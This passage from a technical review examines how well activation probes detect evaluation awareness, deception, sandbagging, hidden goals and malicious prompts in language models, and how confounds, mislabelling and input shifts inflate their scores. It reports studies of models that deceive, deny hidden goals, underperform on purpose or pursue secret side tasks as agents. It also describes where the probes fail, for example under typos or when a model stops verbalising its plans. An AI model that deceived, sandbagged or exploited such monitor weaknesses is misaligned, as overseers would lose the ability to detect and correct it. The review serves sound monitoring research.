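The rewriting also introduced a confound. The rewriting model had filled in answers in some of the multiple-choice versions, and the usual probe at first classified only 55% to 70% of them as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to between 94% and 95%. This artefact hid part of a real effect, but a similar one could create a false effect in another study.

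Matched pairs are two versions of an item that should differ in only one respect. They control for everything the two versions share, but their main limit is that whoever or whatever writes the second version may change more than intended. A crossed test set has a similar limit, since it breaks only the associations that the researcher thought to cross. For example, Devbunova crossed format with purpose but left source aligned with purpose.

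### Can the words alone predict the label?

Researchers can also train an ordinary text classifier on the prompts and compare its score with the probe's. This check takes less compute because it needs no language model. The simplest such classifier uses a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but ignores word order.

Noël (2026) ran this check in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, using 400 prompts on which several studies have scored evaluation-awareness probes. With 725 word features, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.993 in five-fold cross-validation. It averaged 0.515 with shuffled labels, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. The prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. Words such as "choice", "choices" and "would" were associated with the tests, and "write", "message" and "me" with the requests.

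Any probe that responds to the format or source of a prompt would do well on this set, so a high score is weak evidence that a model represents being tested. The same problem appears in research on refusal, where the word counts also gave 0.993 on a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions.

The check does not show that the probes rely on those words. Noël notes that it also does not show that word counts outperform probes, because the classifier learned from the test set's own labels, while the probes in these studies were trained on separate prompts. The probes' scores also vary with the wording of those prompts. A low score for the text classifier would not rule out a confound either, because word counts omit word order and much of style, where a confound may lie.

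Sometimes a text classifier does well without there being a confound. If the property is whether a prompt asks for a poem, for example, the wording should reveal it. Comparing the probe with the classifier is most informative on prompts whose wording points to the wrong label, because a classifier that relies on wording should fail on them.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) made that comparison for probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B beat word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points on each of the three aspects that the study classifies. On the aspect that each query targeted, they reached 79.09%, against about 62% for stronger text baselines, which included short word sequences and sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning). The probes therefore decoded something that these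 baselines missed, but it could still be a subtler pattern in the wording, because an eight-billion-parameter model extracts far more from a text than the baselines do.

### Removing the evidence

Filtering approaches the problem from the other side. The researcher deletes the suspected cue and checks whether the probe still works.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026 version) applies this to three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. The text of a transcript can reveal such behaviour. For example, the system prompt may contain an instruction to underperform, or the model may write out its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Evaluations of text-only monitors filter this way as standard practice, so unfiltered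 probe scores are not comparable with theirs.

The study also trained model organisms, which are models built to show a chosen behaviour for research. These never put the behaviour into words. The AUROC for bias was 0.58, against 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and for sandbagging it was 0.51, against 0.89. A sandbagging probe at 0.51 is useless on such a model. But this comparison changes the model as well as the text. Training may have made the model underperform without any internal state that corresponds to a decision to sandbag, in which case no probe could find one.

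In *The Illusion of Intent*, probes detected malicious intent with an AUROC of 1.0, but deleting the most predictive words reduced it to below 0.10. If the deletion had only removed information, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5. A value below 0.10 means the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the malicious one in more than nine pairs out of ten. The edited prompts must therefore still have differed in some way that the probe detected, with the association reversed, as in the last row of the format example. The result is good evidence that the probes relied on vocabulary, but the size of the fall partly reflects how the deletion changed the prompts.

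The same study also trains probes on pairs of prompts, one malicious and one harmless, that share their vocabulary. In a pilot, this made the probes considerably more robust on such pairs. A separate test is needed to determine whether it helps on other inputs.

A researcher can also subtract a confound from the activations instead of deleting words from the prompt. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this on a claim about types of reasoning in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive problems (abduction is inference to the best explanation), with each type drawn from a different dataset. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source dataset necessarily scored 100% too, because the type and source labels divide the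 problems in the same way.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what remained scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

That conclusion does not follow, because the procedure would have given nearly the same result whatever the model represents, even if it had a perfect internal marker for deduction. The best prediction from a list of features that includes the source reproduces the average activation of each source, so subtracting it leaves all three sources with an average of zero. Since source and type coincide, the three types of reasoning also average zero. When balanced classes share the same average, the logistic regression that fits the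 training data best has weights of zero, so it can only guess.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work subtract only option count and response length. They rightly recommend reporting how well a probe predicts the source. If the scores for source and property are equal, the researcher cannot use the data to tell the two apart. No later adjustment can fix that, so the researcher needs new data in which one source contains several types of reasoning.

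### Truth or the expected answer?

A confound can also come from the situations in which a researcher collects training examples. A common plan for building a lie detector is to train a truth probe where the model answers honestly, then apply it where the model may be lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show why this can fail. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

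| User | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so training a truth probe on ally trials uses the same labels as training a probe for the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping them turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so the probe's AUROCs on rival trials for the secret bit and the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

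Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. The same probe scores 0.994 when it is evaluated against the prescribed answer instead of the truth. A second truth probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the secret bit was still decodable. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

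More ally trials would not have made the labels less ambiguous, and a high score on unseen ally trials does not help either. In a version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two truth probes on the same prompt. One was trained on that prompt and the other on a differently worded one. Both were 100% accurate on unseen ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

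Despite this ambiguity, the ally-only probes still tracked the truth in two other models that Jayabahu trained, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Those models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Training on honest answers does not determine which label a probe will follow elsewhere. The experiment also does not distinguish the prescribed answer from the model's own answer, because the two are identical whenever the model plays the game without mistakes.

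Adding rival trials to the training data makes the two labels differ, but this remedy has several limits. The combined set had 700 examples and the ally set roughly 350. Jayabahu did not test sets of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also contains the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and the combined probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Copying is a less likely explanation there, but Gemma was instructed to deceive and did so only on some trials. Three attempts to use rewards to produce reliable deception about an inferred bit failed. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving.

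### What do the labels mean?

All these checks rely on the labels being correct. Random labelling errors make a probe look worse than it is. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe scores about 98%. Systematic errors are more harmful because they can make the wrong probe score higher than the right one. Suppose a dataset contains 500 transcripts labelled honest and 500 labelled deceptive, but in 400 of the deceptive ones the model is only playing a character. A probe that detects only role play scores 90%. A perfect detector of real deception flags only the remaining 100 transcripts and scores 60%.

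Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this kind of error is hard to avoid. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Anyone who applies that label is making a claim about what the model believes and wants, and both are often unclear from a transcript.

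They give the example of a model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The answers mislead Alice, but the model is probably executing a trained response rather than trying to make her believe anything. By contrast, a poker player who bluffs would act differently if the opponent had different beliefs. To tell which a model is doing, researchers would have to vary what the listener appears to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

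Role play is harder to rule out because researchers often use it to elicit lies. In one scenario from MASK, a dataset for measuring honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to conceal a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short piece of fiction that described its own posture and gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have taken the prompt as a request for a story. Smith and colleagues asked four of Google's models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use. Three of them rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question may have made the models more suspicious, so their ratings are only suggestive evidence of what they assume when they aren't asked.

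A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, and then found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" is a mistake and not a lie, and a dataset that labels it a lie has the wrong label.

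Researchers sometimes avoid guessing at a model's beliefs by labelling a transcript deceptive only if the model states its intention in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But this method builds a confound into the data, because every positive example contains written evidence of deception, and any deception without it is labelled honest. A test on these labels cannot distinguish a probe that detects deception in general from one that detects only deception the model has put into words.

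The evaluation-awareness results also have a labelling problem. Devbunova counts a user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question as "deployment", since it originally came from a user. But it looks like a test, and a model might well take it for one. The probe was wrong on 94.5% of these requests if it is meant to detect where a prompt came from. If it is meant to detect what the model takes the prompt to be, it may have been right on many of them, but confirming that would require evidence that the model took them for tests.

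### When the same words are a lie from one model and true from another

A probe's success is hardest to attribute to the text when the text does not determine the label. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes under these conditions. It narrowed the target from deception to statements that the model believes to be false, which avoids having to establish the model's intent but still requires establishing what it believes.

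They assembled 163,016 transcripts with equal numbers of each label, controlled for length and number of messages, and trained their probes on 152,980 of them. Many of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the reply can be true or false:

| Earlier answer | Reply | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
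| Deceptive | No | No |

In this crossed design, if the four combinations are equally common, neither the word "yes" nor an earlier lie predicts the label by itself. A probe has to combine the two, but a careful reader of the transcript could do that as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues used another language model as the judge and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. That figure measures how well the labels fit their definition of a falsehood, not whether the definition matches what people mean by deception.

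The harder test used eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it had learned to deny. A denial is a lie only if the model has the goal, and is otherwise true. In one comparison, two of the models denied having the same goal, which only one of them had. With the chain of thought removed, their transcripts had the same structure, so the text gave practically no basis for the label. The probe, a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens, still separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. Across the eight models, its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.83 and 0.81 on two, and 0.63 on the last.

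These results are evidence against the view that probes can only read written evidence. They do not contradict the score of 0.51 on silent sandbagging, because the behaviour, the models, the training data and the type of probe all differed. Neither study shows which difference mattered.

The case for the probes has two gaps. A simpler signal, the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives to admitting and to denying a falsehood, had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. The test also included only lies that a monitor had flagged from the chain of thought. The probe did not see that reasoning, but the test still leaves out lies that left no trace in it, an omission that Smith and colleagues warn about.

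Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model with an AUROC of 0.63, whose hidden goal was to underperform at maths, may not believe that it has the goal, in which case its denial would not be a lie and the label would be wrong. They offer independent evidence, including that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but researchers who look for label errors only where a probe does badly will tend to overstate its performance, so they need to check the labels behind high scores just as closely.

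### When a correlated cue is good evidence

One reply is that a monitor may use any cue that works. Doctors diagnose measles from a rash, although the rash is not the virus. If models that sandbag usually have a system prompt telling them to, or write out their plans, then a probe that detects these signs will catch sandbagging. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models, which usually put complex deception into words before carrying it out, so a detector can use that text.

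The reply holds as long as the cue still accompanies the property when the probe is used, which is more doubtful when someone has a reason to break the association. A person who wants help with a crime can choose different words, whereas a rash does not disappear because doctors look for it. Smith and colleagues expect that future models may learn to leave their plans out of the chain of thought, or may not need to write them down. If the cue is in the text, a text classifier may detect it just as well as the probe does.

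Even when a cue stays reliable, a probe that reads it makes systematic errors. The format probe from the first example stays 95% accurate if format and label keep agreeing in 95% of cases, but it is wrong in every case where they disagree, and those may be the cases the operator most needs to catch.

Results from a crossed test set help an operator judge whether this is acceptable. Devbunova's usual probe classified 94.5% of benchmark-style requests as tests, and almost no conversational ones. If 2% of requests to a service are in benchmark style, a probe with these rates would wrongly flag about 1.9% of all requests. On a homework-help service where 40% of requests are pasted exam questions, it would wrongly flag about 38%.

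## Does the score hold when the inputs change?

A crossed test set shows whether a probe reads a confound that the researcher suspected. In use, a probe also meets inputs that differ from its training data in ways nobody thought to test. Robustness is how well its performance holds up under a named set of changes. The list is part of the claim, because a probe may cope with typos and fail on a new topic. The studies in this section cover five kinds of change:

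- **Topic.** A deception probe trained on false answers to factual questions meets a model that hides an insider trade.
- **Style.** The model gives the same answers in slang, or in the voice of a pirate.
- **Spelling.** Users make typos and leave out punctuation.
- **Source.** The prompts come from a dataset that other people compiled, with its own layout and subject matter.
- **Authorship.** People or other models wrote the training text, but the probe has to judge the monitored model's own output. Researchers call text on-policy if the monitored model wrote it and off-policy if not.

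Long inputs were also particularly difficult for Google's probes, Kramár and colleagues found. A probe that stays accurate under natural changes like these may still fail against someone who deliberately searches for inputs it misses.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Suppose a benchmark combines 17 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles them together, so the probe has already trained on prompts from every source that appears in the test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes that advantage:

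1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Score it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat with a newly trained probe until every dataset has had its turn.

For datasets D₁ to D_K, this gives K separate scores:

scoreᵢ = performance on Dᵢ of a probe trained on every Dⱼ with j ≠ i

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this test to linear probes for malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. The prompts included jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read.

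| Model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four models look equally good in cross-validation but differ on held-out datasets. Results for single datasets vary much more than the totals. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it did not, possibly because most of the remaining emails in the training data come from collections of attacks. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in the held-out InjecAgent dataset, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

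Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can often predict a prompt's label by identifying its source dataset. A linear classifier identified the source dataset with 89% accuracy from the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. But Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

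Fomin also reports a 12.5-point gap on held-out datasets that contain both labels, and concludes that single-label datasets don't cause the gap. That doesn't follow, because the training data still included single-label datasets, and the probes could have learned shortcuts from them. Training only on datasets that contain both labels would be a better check.

The test also covers only the variation in the collection. If several datasets come from the same template or generating model, holding one of them out changes little, and the result will be too optimistic.

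### When the ranking holds but the threshold does not

A probe can fail on a new dataset in two ways. It may rank the prompts badly, which lowers the AUROC, or its scores may shift so that the old threshold no longer fits. The shift can differ from one dataset to the next, as in this invented example:

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| Dataset B | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.9 |

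The AUROC is 1 on each dataset because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one from the same source. But with a threshold of 0.5, the probe passes everything in A and flags everything in B, so its accuracy is 50%. Pooling the datasets before computing the AUROC reveals part of the problem. Each harmful prompt in A scores higher than two of the four harmless prompts, and each harmful prompt in B scores higher than all four, so the pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75.

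A larger study of malicious prompts, *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), shows the same pattern. It compares five probes on Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. In cross-validation, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998. The next table gives the results on held-out datasets. The two AUROC columns cover only the seven datasets that contain both labels, while the accuracy covers all 29.

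| Probe | Mean AUROC per dataset | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Neural network, learned weighting of tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Neural network, highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

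The probe with learned weights had the highest AUROC within datasets, at 0.918, but its pooled AUROC was almost 0.11 lower. Its scores were therefore generally higher on some datasets than on others. Some of that difference may come from the test, which trains a new probe for each dataset, whereas an operator would run the same probe on all inputs.

The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to 0.814 on held-out data. The study's figure of 0.918 comes from a different probe, so it can't be used to measure this fall. The fall combines the effect of the shift in inputs with the effect of harder comparisons. In cross-validation, many of the pairs behind the AUROC set a jailbreak against something like a Python exercise. On a held-out dataset, both prompts come from the same source, so they are harder to tell apart even without any shift.

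The probes failed almost completely in some cases, which the average does not show. All five scored below 3% on APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations in which a model uses software tools. Each probe flagged more than 97% of these conversations as malicious.

### Ordinary typos

David and colleagues also tested how the linear probe handles careless typing. They made at most five small changes to each prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or ending a question with a full stop, which altered 3.3 characters on average. The sources stayed the same as in training, so the typos were the only change.

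| Prompts | AUROC | Malicious prompts detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.998 | 97.4% |
| With typos | 0.9925 | 85.4% |

The AUROC barely moved, but the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. The AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all possible false positive rates, and rates below 1% count for only a hundredth of that average. A probe's AUROC can therefore stay almost the same even if the probe gets much worse in the range where an operator would want to use it. Choosing a new threshold doesn't help here, because the 14.6% miss rate is already based on a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the harmless prompts with typos. The typos had pushed some malicious prompts below the highest-scoring harmless ones.

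The score drops largely because the linear probe reads only one token, near the end of the message, where most of the edits were. A typo rotates the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that effect remains ten tokens later. A neural network reading the same token lost as much as the linear probe, while the three probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point.

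A probe that reads more tokens is not always more robust. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the probe that averages over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the single-token probe lost 6.9. The two probes that can give some tokens more weight than others lost about 4. This heavier test also changed the model's behaviour. In one example, Llama refused to explain how to break into the Pentagon, but described the building's security measures when the question contained typos.

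Either of two repairs improved the single-token probe. Adding typos to the training data raised detection from 85.4% to 93.8%. Appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, and reading the probe at the end of that text, raised detection to 98.7%, because the typos were then further from the token where the probe was read.

Typos still hurt the probe's performance less than a change of source did. On the seven held-out datasets with both labels, the linear probe detected an average of only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, even without added typos.

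### Has the model lost the information, or does the probe miss it?

If a probe ranks new inputs badly, the information may still be in the activations, as it was in Jayabahu's game. Researchers can check this by training a second probe on the new inputs and testing it on other examples of the same kind.

| AUROC of the old probe on new inputs | AUROC of a probe trained on new inputs | Likely problem |
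|---|---|---|
| High | High | At most the threshold |
| Low | High | The old probe reads the wrong direction |
| Low | Low | This kind of probe can no longer decode the property |

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied the last possibility for true and false statements. They altered the statements, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. The changes included typos, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and the inverted word order of the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They trained over 2,000 probes across ten models.

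To put the different changes on one scale, they measured how unexpected the altered text was to the model. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about cities, animals and similar topics. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose for every model family and dataset in the study. Translation also lowered the AUROC, even though it did not noticeably raise perplexity. Negation did not lower the AUROC of the neural-network probes. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes failed on negated statements, which Haller and colleagues attribute to the probes, since a retrained probe works on negated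 statements.

The result is good evidence that a model's separation of true from false depends on wording, and that choosing better training data cannot always fix a truth probe. It is weaker evidence about everyday rewording, because Haller and colleagues left out natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate with the same meaning and sufficiently unusual wording. Heavy typos may also destroy the fact itself, for example by garbling the name of a city. The model's own answers also suggest this, because Llama-3.1-8B got worse faster than the probes did when asked directly whether a statement was true. If the model can no longer identify a statement as true, a probe meant to track the model's beliefs should not score it as true either.

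### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

The best-known results on deception come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on scenarios outside the training data. In these scenarios, the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. Logistic regression did best, and the reported AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 even though the topics differed from those in training.

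Scores were much lower on data from the same study when a probe was trained on a smaller model and a single source. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using only the role-play scenarios and tested it on the other datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on another, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on each of these datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the information was still present in the model, but the role-play probe was reading the wrong direction.

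Yoo and Skapars then tested whether the role-play data could have produced a better probe. They split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and searched for a small subset on which a role-play probe would transfer. With 8 to 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on underperformance. Because the search used labels from the target datasets, these figures are an upper limit, not the result of a usable method. When a language model chose the components from descriptions of the role-play data alone, the figures were 0.881 and 0.662.

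In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found even worse transfer on Google's Gemma 3 models. One dataset consists of answers to factual questions under a system prompt that tells the model either to be honest or to lie. The others contain role-play and examples from MASK, the honesty dataset that Smith and colleagues criticised. The table gives AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

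| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.147 is far below chance, so the probe must have picked up something that correlates with lying in one dataset and with honesty in the other, much like the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game.

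Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception and that a universal probe is impossible. One argument is that a probe restricted to one dimension reached only 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed lies. But that dimension was the first principal component, which captures the most variation and doesn't necessarily separate the classes. The full linear probe also scores each activation along a single direction, and it reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The transfer failures are stronger evidence, but they show only that training on one kind of deception did not find a shared direction. Training one probe on all three kinds and testing it on a fourth would be a more direct test.

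### Deception in other styles

Kumar also asked the Gemma models to give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate, formal academic and sarcastic. The standard probe, trained only on plain answers, had an average AUROC over the eight styles of 0.652 on the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 on the 4-billion, 0.609 on the 12-billion and 0.485 on the 27-billion. On the largest model, asking for a different style reduced the probe's performance to chance level.

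Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. On these unseen styles, the new probes averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion model and 0.983 for the 27-billion one. It looks as if varied training data had raised the AUROC of the largest model from 0.485 to 0.983. But the second experiment also read a different layer, and at that layer the standard probe was already much better:

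| Unseen style | Standard training, layer 27 | Standard training, layer 34 | Style-varied training, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, style-varied training raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983, removing more than three quarters of the remaining ranking errors. Most of the recovery, though, came with the change of layer. Kumar acknowledges the change but still concludes that narrow training data caused the entire collapse. The change of layer may not fully explain the recovery either. On the 4-billion model, the standard probe averaged 0.778 on these four styles in the first experiment and 0.916 in the second, and Kumar cites the change of layer as a reason only for the 27-billion model.

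It is also unclear what the improved probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer. The standard probes scored these as highly as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. They therefore seem to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it. Style-varied training may just have taught the probe to recognise that instruction in more styles. This may be enough for an operator who wants to know whether a model is acting on deceptive instructions, but it is not evidence about lies that a model tells without being asked.

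### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The strongest evidence that deception probes can generalise comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose work on hidden goals the previous section described. They also tested their probes on AI agents carrying out long tasks with software tools. Some agents had a secret instruction to pursue a harmful side task, and the researchers used the probe to detect the steps in which they did so. The best AUROCs were 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 in the BashArena environments.

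Both the setting and the authorship changed. The training data came from 28 families of examples, mostly short conversations built from existing datasets, and the monitored models wrote hardly any of the text. The result shows that off-policy training can work for on-policy text, but only a direct comparison could show whether it works as well as on-policy training.

Authorship can also be a confound. If a researcher took the lies from the monitored model and the honest answers from an existing dataset, a probe could score well by recognising the model's own writing. To prevent this, Hollinsworth and colleagues added off-policy examples to the families that contained on-policy ones.

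Two features of the test make the result more convincing than most. First, the harmless examples include the early steps of agents that had the secret instruction but had not yet acted on it. A probe that detected only the instruction, as Kumar's may do, would have flagged those steps too. Second, the AUROC kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000, so the probes had not reached their limit.

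However, the shift was smaller than the change from conversations to agents suggests. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and subtracted one probe score from the other. The inserted question makes the agent's transcript more like the training data, much of which also ends with a question about the model's earlier conduct. The subtraction also removes drift that affects both scores equally. If an unfamiliar context adds c to both scores, the difference is (s₁ + c) − (s₂ + c) = s₁ − s₂.

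Probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by as much as 0.33, compared with at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion parameters or more.

### How many examples, and of what kinds?

More data helps most when it adds something the probe has not seen. Checkervarty (2026) studied this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, using conversations written by language models. Each probe on Gemma-3-27B had to detect one of three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversation. The instruction-following failures, for example, included refusing without good reason and contradicting a document the user had supplied.

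Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC A as the number of training examples n grew:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the level at which the curve starts, U the level it approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. At n = m the fraction equals one half, so m is the number of examples that delivers half the possible gain. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test, the median m was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. The concepts differed in how well one kind prepared a probe for the others:

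| Concept | Examples from a mixture needed to match one of the right kind | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic data | AUROC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | About 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | About 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | About 5 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

In the last two columns, the probe is trained on one kind of data and tested on all the others, the reverse of leave-one-dataset-out testing. On real data, a probe trained on one kind of instruction failure did little better than guessing on the rest. Developers could run this check before deployment to see whether one kind of training data is enough for a concept.

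Having more examples did not make up for missing kinds of examples. When Checkervarty told the models generating the training data only what instruction-following means, training on the resulting 590 examples gave an average AUROC of 0.71. A probe trained on the evaluation data itself could reach 0.98. More detailed prompts worked better, but they described how the evaluation sets had been built, so those results don't show how a probe would handle kinds of examples that nobody foresaw.

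Real examples of misbehaviour may also be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples, instead of keeping the classes equal in size, raised the AUROC of the best five probes by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on MASK. Doubling the positives with examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but adding enough generated examples for a tenfold or twentyfold increase made the probes worse.

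Almost all of these gains were measured in-distribution. The one test under distribution shift applied the email probes to spam text messages, where the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. The results therefore support the title's claim of "reliable" for new examples from the same source, but provide little evidence of robustness.

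### Why do the results disagree?

The variety of the training data explains part of the disagreement. Kumar's probes and those of Yoo and Skapars were each trained on one kind of deception and transferred badly, while Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 28 families and got good results in a new setting. Kumar's comparison at a fixed layer is the most direct evidence for this, because only the training data changed.

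Fomin's probes trained on 16 datasets at a time and still lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC, so variety in the training data is not enough. Two differences from the work of Hollinsworth and colleagues might explain the loss. The first is the balance of labels within each source. Most of Fomin's datasets carried a single label, so a probe could score well in training by recognising the source. Many of the families that Hollinsworth and colleagues built contain honest and deceptive versions of similar conversations, so recognising the source helps much less. The second is the target. "Malicious" covers requests for dangerous information, jailbreaks and hidden instructions, which may have as little in common as the kinds of instruction failure in Checkervarty's study. Neither explanation has been tested directly. A test would need two training sets of the same size and variety, one with both labels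 in every source and one without.

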